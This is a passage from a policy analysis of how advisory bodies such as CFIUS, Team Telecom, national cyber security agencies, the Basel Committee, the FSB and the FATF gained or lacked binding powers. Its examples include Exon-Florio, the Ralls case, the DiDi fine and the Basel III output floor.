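In 1987 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu planned to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, which supplied chips to the American military. The commerce and defense secretaries failed to persuade President Reagan to block the sale, but the companies then dropped it because of opposition in Congress. The dispute drew attention to a gap in the law. Unless a takeover broke antitrust, environmental or securities law, the president could stop it only by declaring a national emergency.

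Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio sponsored an amendment to close the gap. The Treasury, which chaired the committee, opposed it. The draft amendment covered "essential commerce" as well as national security, and Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill containing it, partly because of that phrase. Congress removed the phrase, and the Exon-Florio amendment became law in August 1988. It let the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover if there was credible evidence of a threat to national security and other laws were inadequate.

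The amendment did not mention CFIUS, but Reagan delegated the reviews, investigations and recommendations to it by executive order and kept the final decision himself. He needed officials to examine takeovers under his new power, and the departments concerned already sat on the committee. Given its record, the committee's reputation can hardly have been the reason, so the fourth candidate condition, expert staff with a reputation, was not necessary here. The Treasury, which chaired the committee, could not prevent the change as Europe's telecoms regulators had prevented theirs, because Congress did not need its help to write the law.

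### 2007: a deal the committee had approved

In 2006 DP World, a ports company owned by the government of Dubai, was buying a British company that ran commercial operations at six American ports. The committee cleared the deal after its initial 30-day review. Many members of Congress believed that a 1992 amendment required a full investigation whenever a foreign government controlled the buyer. The committee's officials replied that the amendment applied only if the deal could affect national security, and they had concluded that it could not. DP World sold the American operations in response to the uproar.

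The complaint this time was that the committee had not used a power it already had, and Congress responded mainly by supervising it more closely. Representative Carolyn Maloney's bill passed the House 423 to 0, and Senator Christopher Dodd introduced the Senate version that became the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007. The act established the committee in statute. It required senior officials to certify to Congress that each cleared deal left no unresolved security concerns, and it allowed Congress to request confidential briefings. It also let the committee impose conditions on companies and penalise breaches. Congress therefore gained from putting the committee into statute, which fits the third candidate condition.

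### 2018: a wider reach

Legislators proposed the next law because they were worried about Chinese investment in American technology companies, including minority stakes that the committee could not review, rather than in response to a single deal. Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill in November 2017, and Representative Robert Pittenger sponsored a matching one in the House, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *CFIUS Reform Legislation Introduced in Congress* (2017). The legislation became law the following August as part of the annual defense bill. The grid reliability rules had also passed inside a larger bill.

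The 2018 law covered some minority investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and purchases of land near military bases. It required filings for certain deals and let the committee suspend a deal during a review. It also provided for filing fees and $20 million a year. As Covington (2018) observed, the law's main provisions do not single out any country, though it orders regular reports on investment from China alone.

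| Year | Trigger | Sponsors | Step added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Investment by oil exporters | President Ford | 1 |
| 1988 | Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild | Exon, Florio | 6, in the president's hands |
| 2007 | Dubai Ports deal | Maloney, Dodd | 3, plus 5 and 6 for conditions on individual deals |
| 2018 | Chinese investment in technology | Cornyn, Feinstein, Pittenger | 4, through compulsory filing, and a wider reach |

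### How a review works today

1. **Filing.** The companies send a short declaration or a full notice. Filing is voluntary for most deals. It is compulsory for some that involve export-controlled technology, and for some in which a foreign government gains a substantial interest in a sensitive business.
2. **Review.** The committee has 30 days to assess a declaration and 45 to review a notice. Officials consider what the buyer might intend and be able to do, how vulnerable the American business is, and what would follow if the buyer exploited that.
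3. **Investigation.** If concerns remain, the committee can take another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. Deals that involve foreign governments or critical infrastructure normally go through this stage too.
4. **Conditions.** The committee can clear a deal on terms, such as keeping certain facilities in the United States, restricting access to data or appointing a director whom the government approves. Member departments check compliance, partly through site visits.
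5. **Presidential decision.** If no conditions would be enough, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. Most companies give up before this point.

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counts 347 filings, of which 140 were declarations and 207 were notices. Of the notices, 114 went to investigation and 25 led to conditions. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, often to gain time to negotiate. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because of national security concerns. The president decided two of the year's cases. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), the share of notices that companies withdrew and refiled rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025. The statutory deadlines therefore understate how long a difficult case takes.

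Presidents made nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, or about one in 250. Refiled notices count twice, so the rate per deal is somewhat higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists eleven deals that presidents have blocked since 1990, including one in 2026, though the government ultimately did not enforce two of the orders.

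### Why companies file before anyone makes them

The committee's power to call in a deal never expires, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out. A foreign buyer that does not file can complete the purchase, run the business for years and then receive an order to sell it. If the committee clears a deal, the buyer gets a "safe harbour", which means the government will not reopen the case unless the companies gave false information or seriously broke their conditions. Filing takes a few months and some legal fees, but not filing leaves a risk that would probably also worry later lenders and purchasers.

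Ralls, an American company owned by Chinese nationals, took that risk in March 2012, when it bought four wind farm projects in Oregon without filing. The sites were in or near restricted airspace where the US Navy tested drones. In June the committee asked Ralls to file, and over the summer it ordered the company to stop building, clear the sites and stay away from them. In September President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls sued, and in July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had violated the company's right to due process by not letting it see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president decided. The court would not review the president's judgement about the security threat itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2016).

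The committee rarely needs to go that far. In 2025 it identified thousands of deals that nobody had reported, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Companies also abandon deals for fear of a bad result, without a president blocking them. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2016 that companies had abandoned nearly half of the deals investigated since 1990. That share has probably fallen, because more than half of all notices now go to investigation and most of those deals survive.

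The bargain works only if companies trust the safe harbour. In 2006 the committee cleared the French company Alcatel's purchase of Lucent, an American telecoms manufacturer, on the condition that it could reopen the case if the companies broke their security agreement. Business groups objected because they had treated clearance as final until then.

### Team Telecom, a group that worked through licences

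A foreign company that wants to carry calls between the United States and other countries needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). For more than 20 years, officials from the Justice and Defense departments, and later Homeland Security, met informally as "Team Telecom" to advise the FCC on the security risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). Team Telecom relied on the FCC's power, as CFIUS relies on the president's, but it had no deadlines. When the state-owned operator China Mobile applied, the FCC waited seven years for the group's recommendation, then refused the licence in May 2019 (Nextgov, *Senators Call for Legislation to Ensure Security Reviews of Foreign Telecoms*, 2020).

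In April 2020 President Donald Trump replaced the group by executive order with a formal committee with named members, a source of funding and deadlines, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Executive Order Establishes Committee for Assessing Foreign Investment* (2020). The telecoms lawyer Kent Bressie (2020) warned that the deadlines contained significant loopholes and that companies now faced a greater risk of losing licences they already held. The second warning proved correct in October 2021, when the FCC revoked the American operating authority of China Telecom, another state-owned company, on the recommendation of security agencies.

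The order moved the group from step 1 to step 2. Two months later, a Senate subcommittee urged Congress to give the group statutory authority. Without a statute, a later president can undo the arrangement with another order, as presidents have done with other committees. The committee also advises the FCC, an independent commission that can reject its advice, whereas CFIUS advises the president who appoints most of its members.

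### Secrecy, scope and political use

With few exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep secret even the fact that companies have filed. Its orders against Ralls did not disclose the threat or the evidence. Defenders of this secrecy say that companies would otherwise hold back sensitive information, and that publicity can hurt a harmless deal. The share price of Verio, an American internet company, reportedly fell in 2000 while the committee investigated its sale to a Japanese buyer. The committee did not oppose the sale. Members of Congress can now ask for briefings, and companies can see unclassified evidence, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the committee treats similar deals alike.

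Some lawyers argued that the 2018 law left terms such as "critical technologies" too open, a complaint that Treasury regulations partly address by tying that term to existing export-control lists. Many legislators instead think the committee's reach is too narrow. In 2022 the Treasury found that the committee had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The Treasury has since expanded the list of bases near which the committee can review land purchases. Bills introduced in 2026 would extend the committee's jurisdiction over land further and make the interior secretary a member, according to the Congressional Record's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2026).

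The charge of political use is harder to answer. In January 2025 President Joe Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, after the committee's members had failed to agree. Trump reopened the review and allowed the purchase under an agreement that gave the government some rights in U.S. Steel. Supporters of the reversal can say the agreement removed the risk, but Nippon Steel had also offered commitments before Biden's decision, and both presidents had opposed the sale during an election campaign in which steelworkers' votes mattered. The law requires credible evidence of a threat, yet no court will review whether the president's evidence met that test. Because CFIUS's strongest power belongs to an elected politician, the committee is open to political control by design.

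## Cyber agencies and the choice between advising and enforcing

Foreign buyers have good reason to tell CFIUS about their deals, but a hacked company often has good reason to hide the attack, since reporting it can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and a fine. Governments therefore have to decide whether the agency that helps victims should also be able to punish them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises and leaves punishment to other bodies. France and Germany gave binding powers to agencies that had begun as advisers, and China turned a coordinating office into one of the world's most powerful internet regulators. A 2022 US law will require companies to report attacks, but the requirement has not yet taken effect.

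### Do fines drive reports away?

Cyber agencies need victims' reports because attackers reuse their methods. If a water company explains how hackers got into its network, the agency can warn other water companies, sometimes within hours. Those who favor keeping advice and enforcement separate argue that a victim will tell an adviser more, and sooner, than it would tell a body that can fine it. If so, an adviser that gained the power to punish might learn less about attacks.

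The best-known support comes from American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, invited pilots to report near misses and promised leniency. Many pilots still did not trust the FAA, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names. NASA has since received more than two million reports. Because the FAA had already promised leniency, sending the reports to NASA instead probably made a difference. But a pilot decides alone whether to report a mistake, while a company consults its lawyers and considers its customers and share price as well as the regulator.

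The evidence from cybersecurity is less favourable to the argument. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, it found that only about a fifth of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. The FBI doesn't fine victims, so fear of FBI fines doesn't explain why most of them kept quiet. In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits for sharing technical details of attacks, and largely barred regulators from using those details against them. The government also built a system to exchange the details automatically. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the volume shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor had withdrawn over security concerns.

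Compulsory reporting to a body that can issue fines has produced many reports. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, received about 3,300 reports of data breaches in the year before the GDPR took effect and about 14,000 in the year after. Fewer than one in 200 of the cases it closed led to a fine or an improvement plan. Many of the reports concerned small errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

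Fear of fines is therefore only one reason companies don't report, and a legal duty to report can overcome it. But the number of reports doesn't show how much an agency learns from them. A company that has to report may send the minimum its lawyers allow, while one that trusts an adviser may let the adviser's engineers into its systems. No study seems to have compared how much advisory and enforcement agencies learn from each victim.

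### Britain's adviser and its twelve regulators

The NCSC opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and brought together several government cyber teams. The government set it up without legislation, although GCHQ itself has a statutory basis in the Intelligence Services Act 1994. Regulations made in 2018 name GCHQ as the national incident response team, but the NCSC can't compel a company to do anything. It is at step 2 of the scale.

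The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which implemented an EU directive, gave enforcement to sector regulators, such as those for water, energy and transport. There are now 12 of these regulators, according to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) from DSIT, the government department responsible for the Bill. The NCSC publishes a framework for judging how well a company protects its systems, and regulators can use it in their inspections.

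The NCSC has tried to reassure victims by promising confidentiality. In 2019 it said it would never pass specific information to a regulator without first seeking the victim's consent, according to ITPro's *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator*. The Record's *UK businesses could escape data breach fines if they engage with NCSC* reported that in 2023 the NCSC and the ICO were "increasingly concerned" that ransomware victims were hiding attacks. That September the NCSC repeated its promise in a memorandum with the ICO, which agreed to explore how it could show that working with the NCSC reduces penalties. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the National Crime Agency later made the same confidentiality promise.

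Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, later benefited from this approach. The ICO proposed fining it £6.09 million after a ransomware attack in 2022, but settled for £3.07 million, citing the company's cooperation with the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the health service among its reasons (ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025)). It is unclear how much of the reduction was for contacting the NCSC.

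Companies reported only 13 incidents to sector regulators under the 2018 regulations in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to September 2025, 204 of them nationally significant. The figures cover different years, and the NCSC deals with the whole economy, so we can't conclude from them that companies confided in the adviser and avoided the regulators. The law also only required companies to report incidents that significantly disrupted their services. But DSIT adds that several high-profile attacks appeared in the press without regulators receiving the details that the law required.

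The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would widen the duty. Companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, copying each to GCHQ, even if an attack had compromised a system without yet disrupting it. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers' later additions include an amendment on AI-related incidents (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Bill was close to becoming law in late November 2026, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

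The Bill leaves punishment to the regulators but weakens the barrier between them and the NCSC. As introduced, it would let GCHQ share information with the regulators for purposes such as cyber security, and would lift most duties of confidentiality that prevent this. In 2023 the NCSC could say that the 1994 act made it illegal to pass on victims' reports. Under the Bill, its promise not to pass them on would probably depend more on its own policy.

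The NCSC itself supports the change. In April 2025 Ellison, the centre's director of national resilience, argued in *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors* that the country now needed "legislative and regulatory tools" to raise its defences.

### The American reporting law that is still waiting for its rule

In November 2018 Congress turned part of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The law gave it a firmer legal basis but few new powers over companies. CISA mostly scans networks, issues warnings and offers free help. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in their systems, and since 2021 it has been able to make internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable equipment. For almost five years it was also a regulator, enforcing security standards at chemical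 plants until Congress let that power lapse in July 2023.

The weakness of voluntary reporting became obvious in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a fuel pipeline that supplies much of the American east coast. The company called the FBI, but CISA's acting head told senators that it had not contacted CISA directly. Fear of a fine from CISA cannot explain this, because CISA had no power to fine the company.

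That attack, and an earlier one that spread through software from the company SolarWinds, helped to persuade Congress to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The law tries to combine compulsion with trust:

- A company in a critical sector must report a substantial attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24.
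- Regulators generally can't use the report to punish the company, and plaintiffs can't use it in court.
- If the company stays silent, CISA can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.
- CISA can pass what it learns from a subpoena to regulators and prosecutors.

A company gets protection only if it reports before being subpoenaed. CFIUS's safe harbour gives foreign buyers a similar reason to come forward.

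The duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that it estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters asked for a narrower rule. It missed the October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information.

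CISA has also shrunk. Trump's 2026 budget proposed cutting its staff from 3,732 to 2,649 (eSecurity Planet's *Trump’s 2026 Budget Guts CISA* (2025)). By May 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its workforce through buyouts and budget cuts, and the next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts and $707 million, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The government had also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major attacks. A source told Axios that Trump still associates CISA with its first director, Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 presidential election, which Trump lost.

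By September 2026 the policy had partly reversed, and CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). CISA's statute had kept the agency in existence but had not protected its staff or budget.

The cuts may also have harmed trust. An industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat information with. That is one person's view, and some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, but it suggests that an advisory agency can lose companies' cooperation even if it never fines them.

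### How the French and German agencies gained binding powers

France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI both began by advising, mostly their own governments. ANSSI, the national agency for information system security, works under the prime minister. The BSI, the federal office for information security, works under the interior ministry and grew out of a cipher office in the foreign intelligence service.

| Year | Agency | Law or order | What it added |
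|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | BSI | Act of December 1990 | Existence in law, with the task of advising and certifying products |
| 2009 | ANSSI | Prime minister's decree | Its own staff, replacing a smaller directorate |
| 2009 | BSI | BSI Act | Protection of federal networks and public warnings about unsafe products |
| 2013 | ANSSI | Military Programming Law | Compulsory security rules, incident reports and inspections for vital operators |
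| 2015 | BSI | IT Security Act | Security standards and incident reports for critical infrastructure, with fines up to €100,000 |
| 2021 | BSI | Second IT Security Act | Fines of up to €20 million for companies |
| 2023 | ANSSI | Military Programming Law | Orders to block internet domains that attackers use, and compulsory reports of serious software flaws |
| 2025 | BSI | Act implementing the EU's NIS2 directive | About 29,500 organisations covered, with fines up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover |

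ANSSI went from step 2 to step 4 and, in effect, step 5 in a single law. About 250 vital operators, whose names are secret, must follow security rules that the prime minister issues on ANSSI's advice. ANSSI inspects the operators, and criminal courts can fine companies that refuse to comply up to €750,000. The government's 2024 bill to implement NIS2, an EU directive that extends cybersecurity rules to many more organisations, also proposed leaving fines to a separate body, in this case a commission. France keeps ANSSI apart from the intelligence services that carry out attacks, partly so that companies will trust it, whereas Britain placed the NCSC inside GCHQ.

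The BSI, by contrast, can fine companies itself, which puts it at step 6. Reports from operators of critical infrastructure still rose from about 250 in 2018–19 to more than 700 in 2023–24, although German companies should have become reluctant to contact it if the argument for separate roles were right. German law covered more organisations over time, and it requires reports of serious faults that could interrupt a service even if they have not yet, which Britain's regulations did not require. The rise is therefore better evidence of the reporting duty's effect than of trust, but it shows that a body with the power to fine can still hear about attacks.

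The sharper dispute in Germany is over the BSI's place under the interior ministry, which also oversees police forces that want to exploit software flaws to read suspects' messages. Critics have argued for years that the BSI should be independent, because companies and researchers might otherwise hesitate to report flaws that the police could use. Separating advice from fines would not remove that fear, because it concerns what else the government might do with a report.

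No single disaster led either country to grant these powers. Hackers broke into the German parliament's network in spring 2015, weeks before parliament passed the IT Security Act, but the cabinet had already approved the bill in December 2014. In France, a senator's report recommended compulsory incident reporting in 2012, and the government added it to a defence bill that parliament had to pass anyway. Both agencies also met the fourth candidate condition, because by then they employed many of their governments' specialists.

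### China's internet office and the DiDi fine

China's agency moved furthest from coordinating to enforcing. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a State Internet Information Office to coordinate the many departments that regulated the internet. It shared its staff with the government's existing information office. The new office took over the licensing of online news, so it was never purely a coordinating body, but the telecoms ministry and the police held most of the powers over internet companies.

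In February 2014 the Communist Party created a leading group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary. Leading groups are committees that coordinate ministries on the party's behalf and have no basis in legislation. The internet office, known in English as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), became the group's staff. That August the State Council authorised the CAC to regulate online content nationwide and enforce the rules.

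The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, put the CAC in charge of coordinating cybersecurity and gave it supervisory powers. In 2018 the party upgraded the leading group to a permanent commission. Laws on data security and personal information gave the CAC more powers in 2021, including fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's turnover for serious misuse of personal data. The office had started with borrowed staff and reached step 6 within ten years.

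DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion, although the CAC had reportedly urged it to wait.

1. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and barred DiDi from registering new users.
2. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's main app, and days later 25 related apps.
3. On 16 July officials from seven departments, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, moved into DiDi's offices.
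4. In December DiDi announced that it would leave the New York exchange, and it did so in June 2022.
5. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each.

The CAC listed 16 violations going back to 2015, including the illegal collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones and 107 million records of passengers' faces. It also said that DiDi had endangered national security, but did not publish the evidence. The fine was between 4 and 5 per cent of DiDi's 2021 revenue, close to the legal maximum. DiDi accepted it without appealing. In January 2023 the CAC let DiDi register new users again.

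Other governments could copy parts of this. The CAC could use the app stores to make a company comply, as regulators elsewhere use licences and merger approvals, and having a single office reduced the confusion among many departments. But the speed depended on China's political system. The CAC's authority came first from the party leader's chairmanship and a cabinet notice, and only later from a law. When it opened the DiDi review, the published rules dealt with equipment purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. A revision that clearly covered foreign share listings took effect seven months later, in February 2022. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley has argued that because the CAC is both a party and a state body, it is also unclear how far ordinary administrative law applies to it. A European or American company in DiDi's position would probably have gone to court, as Ralls and WhatsApp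 did.

China also depends less on companies' trust. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the telecoms ministry within two days. When Alibaba engineers found a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j, they told its developers first, and the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months.

### Where separate roles have worked

The split between adviser and enforcer has worked best in British telecoms. In 2020 American sanctions threatened the chip supply of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident in the security of the company's future products. Ministers then told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to enforce such decisions and let Ofcom, the communications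 regulator, fine companies up to 10 per cent of turnover for poor security. The NCSC needed no enforcement powers because ministers acted on its judgement and a single specialised regulator could monitor the few large companies involved.

The 2018 regulations divided the work the same way, but the results were poorer because the duty to report was too narrow and companies did not always obey it. An adviser's expertise cannot make up for regulators not hearing about attacks. This division therefore seems to work when the law already requires companies to report serious incidents. The adviser then needs its promise of confidentiality only to get details that a compulsory form would miss. It also helps if the enforcer visibly credits cooperation, as the ICO did with Advanced, and if the adviser keeps its experienced staff, since companies deal with people they know.

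The German arrangement is probably better where a country has no capable regulator for a sector. Keeping the adviser free of enforcement powers would protect companies' trust in it, but nobody could act when a company ignored its advice.

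## Influence without a statute: banking standards, money-laundering lists and the British Takeover Panel

An adviser without powers can still change behaviour if others have a reason to act on its decisions. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that national legislators turn into law for their own banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, and international banks become wary of countries on its lists. In Britain, the firms that arranged company takeovers obeyed the Takeover Panel for 38 years before it gained statutory powers. The Basel Committee and FATF remain at step 2 of the scale, with staff but no legal powers.

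### Banking standards that members write into their own law

In June 1974 German supervisors closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, during the American business day. Other banks had already paid it German marks but did not receive the dollars it owed them in New York. According to the Basel Committee's history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries responded by creating the committee, made up of supervisors, at the end of that year, and it first met in February 1975. Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitments.

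The Basel Committee's 1988 accord called for banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses, and risk weights make safer assets count for less. A mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to an ordinary company at full value. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord.

Goodwill among supervisors only partly explains that success. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint capital standard, and other governments feared that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in a 1998 article that American politicians wanted an international deal because American banks would otherwise have lost business under stricter domestic rules, especially to Japanese rivals. These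 pressures better explain why Japan agreed than why dozens of countries with no large international banks later copied the accord. Those countries may have found it easier to borrow a respected standard than to write one.

The output floor, a more recent rule, shows how a committee text becomes law. Large banks may calculate risk weights with their own models, and supervisors suspected that some models understated risk. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the committee's standard formula. Suppose the formula gives risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The 8 per cent minimum would require €4.8 billion of capital without the floor, but with it the bank must count €72.5 billion of assets and hold €5.8 billion of capital.

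| Date | What happened | Legal effect on banks in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | The committee published the floor, to start in 2022 | None |
| March 2020 | Its governing body delayed the start to 2023 because of Covid-19 | None |
| October 2021 | The European Commission proposed a regulation | None |
| May 2024 | EU legislators finished adopting it | Binding, from a later date |
| January 2025 | The floor began at 50 per cent | Banks must comply |
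| January 2030 | The floor is due to reach 72.5 per cent | Full effect |

EU legislators also changed the rule when they adopted it. Most European companies have no credit rating, and the standard formula treats unrated companies as fairly risky, so legislators gave banks temporary relief on loans to the safer ones.

### How much of Basel III is in force

The floor belongs to the final part of Basel III, the committee's response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee reported in October 2025 that about 80 per cent of member jurisdictions had the floor and the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk in force by the end of September. Nearly 70 per cent had a rule in force on derivatives whose counterparties become less creditworthy, and nearly 40 per cent had the rules on trading losses. In a later update, the committee put the share at about 85 per cent for the floor and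 the credit and operational risk rules, and at just over 40 per cent for the rules on trading losses. It expected nearly all members to finish by April 2027.

Each of these percentages covers one rule. Only about a third of members had every revised standard in force in September 2025, and Turkey and India had none in full effect, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

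Counting countries equally also hides the largest gaps. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial reforms for the G20 group of large economies, weighed the gaps by the size of each country's banking market. Its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that the most important were in Britain and the United States, neither of which had applied the last of the 2017 measures. Britain plans to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, but large banks campaigned against them and the regulators never finished them. In March 2026 the regulators issued new proposals with adjustments specific to the United States, according to *Basel III*, a comparison by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars.

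When a member adopts a rule late or weakens it, the Basel Committee can do little except publish an assessment. In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because they exempted many derivatives with ordinary companies from a capital charge. Ten years later EU legislators kept the exemption. The committee's assessors are now checking members' leverage ratio rules and expect to publish reports on the United States and the EU in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*.

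### A forum that became a board without gaining powers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The forum brought finance ministries, central banks and supervisors together with standard setters such as the Basel Committee. In April 2009, during the global financial crisis, G20 leaders replaced the forum with the FSB, adding the large emerging economies as members and promising a stronger mandate.

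The new body received a charter and a larger secretariat, and in 2013 it became an association under Swiss law, which allows it to sign contracts in its own name. But the charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB's decisions are not binding. The first candidate condition, a visible failure, was as strong as it could be, and heads of government sponsored the body. But no world legislature existed to grant it powers, and a treaty would have required governments to give up control over banks that their own taxpayers might have to rescue.

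Members do accept an obligation to undergo peer reviews, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. In a country review, officials from other members examine how one country has carried out the reforms. A thematic review compares all members on one subject. A review published in October 2026 covered public backstops, which are temporary government funds that keep a failing bank running while the authorities wind it up. It found gaps, according to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026). China and the EU were among the jurisdictions that did badly, according to Wood's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general.

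The G20 asked for a broader review because it worried that governments were losing interest. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and American bank regulator, led it. The interim report of October 2025 describes a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". Governments had largely carried out the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis, but their record on later ones was uneven. The report suggests that the crisis spurred the early work and that the pandemic may have diverted regulators afterwards. In the foreword to its annual report, the FSB (2026) confirmed the slowdown and said it would look for the causes. The follow-up sent to the G20 in October 2026 examines whether the FSB designs its policies in a way that helps members apply them.

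Peer reviews continued throughout this period, so they were not enough to keep governments making progress. It is harder to tell how much they helped, because the later reforms deal with investment funds and crypto-assets, which regulators know less well than banks, and governments have had less time to adopt them.

### Lists that make banks cautious

The G7 created the FATF in 1989. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, which include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Teams of about five experts from other countries visit each country for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members debate the team's report and agree the final text. If a country does badly and does not improve in time, the members can put it on one of two lists, which they update every February, June and October.

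The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them under increased monitoring, and the black list names those that are not cooperating. The FATF asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks to business with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as cutting financial ties. In early 2021 only Iran and North Korea were on the black list, and Myanmar joined them in October 2022.

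A grey listing does not restrict payments, but foreign banks react to it. Many smaller countries rely on correspondent banks, large banks that make international payments for other banks. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, many of these banks keep country-risk ratings in automated systems and update them when the FATF publishes a list. A worse rating can mean more paperwork for each payment, lower payment limits or the end of the relationship. Banks have reason to be careful because their own regulators can punish them. HSBC, for example, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures to stop money laundering.

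Some governments have also written the lists into law. In January 2024 Britain began to define high-risk countries as those on either FATF list, so a FATF decision could change British banks' legal duties without a vote in Parliament.

### What a grey listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated how much foreign money a country loses when it is listed. They used quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. The main difficulty is that the FATF lists countries with weak money-laundering controls, and such countries often have other problems that deter investors. The researchers had to allow for those problems, but they had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

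They used a machine-learning technique called lasso, which fits a regression but adds a penalty for every coefficient that isn't zero, so that variables that contribute little drop out. The version they chose has three steps:

1. Lasso selects the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Lasso selects the variables that best predict whether a country is on the grey list.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of listing on inflows, using both sets of variables as controls.

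The second step matters because a variable that predicts inflows only weakly may still be closely tied to listing. Leaving it out would mix its effect into the estimated effect of listing.

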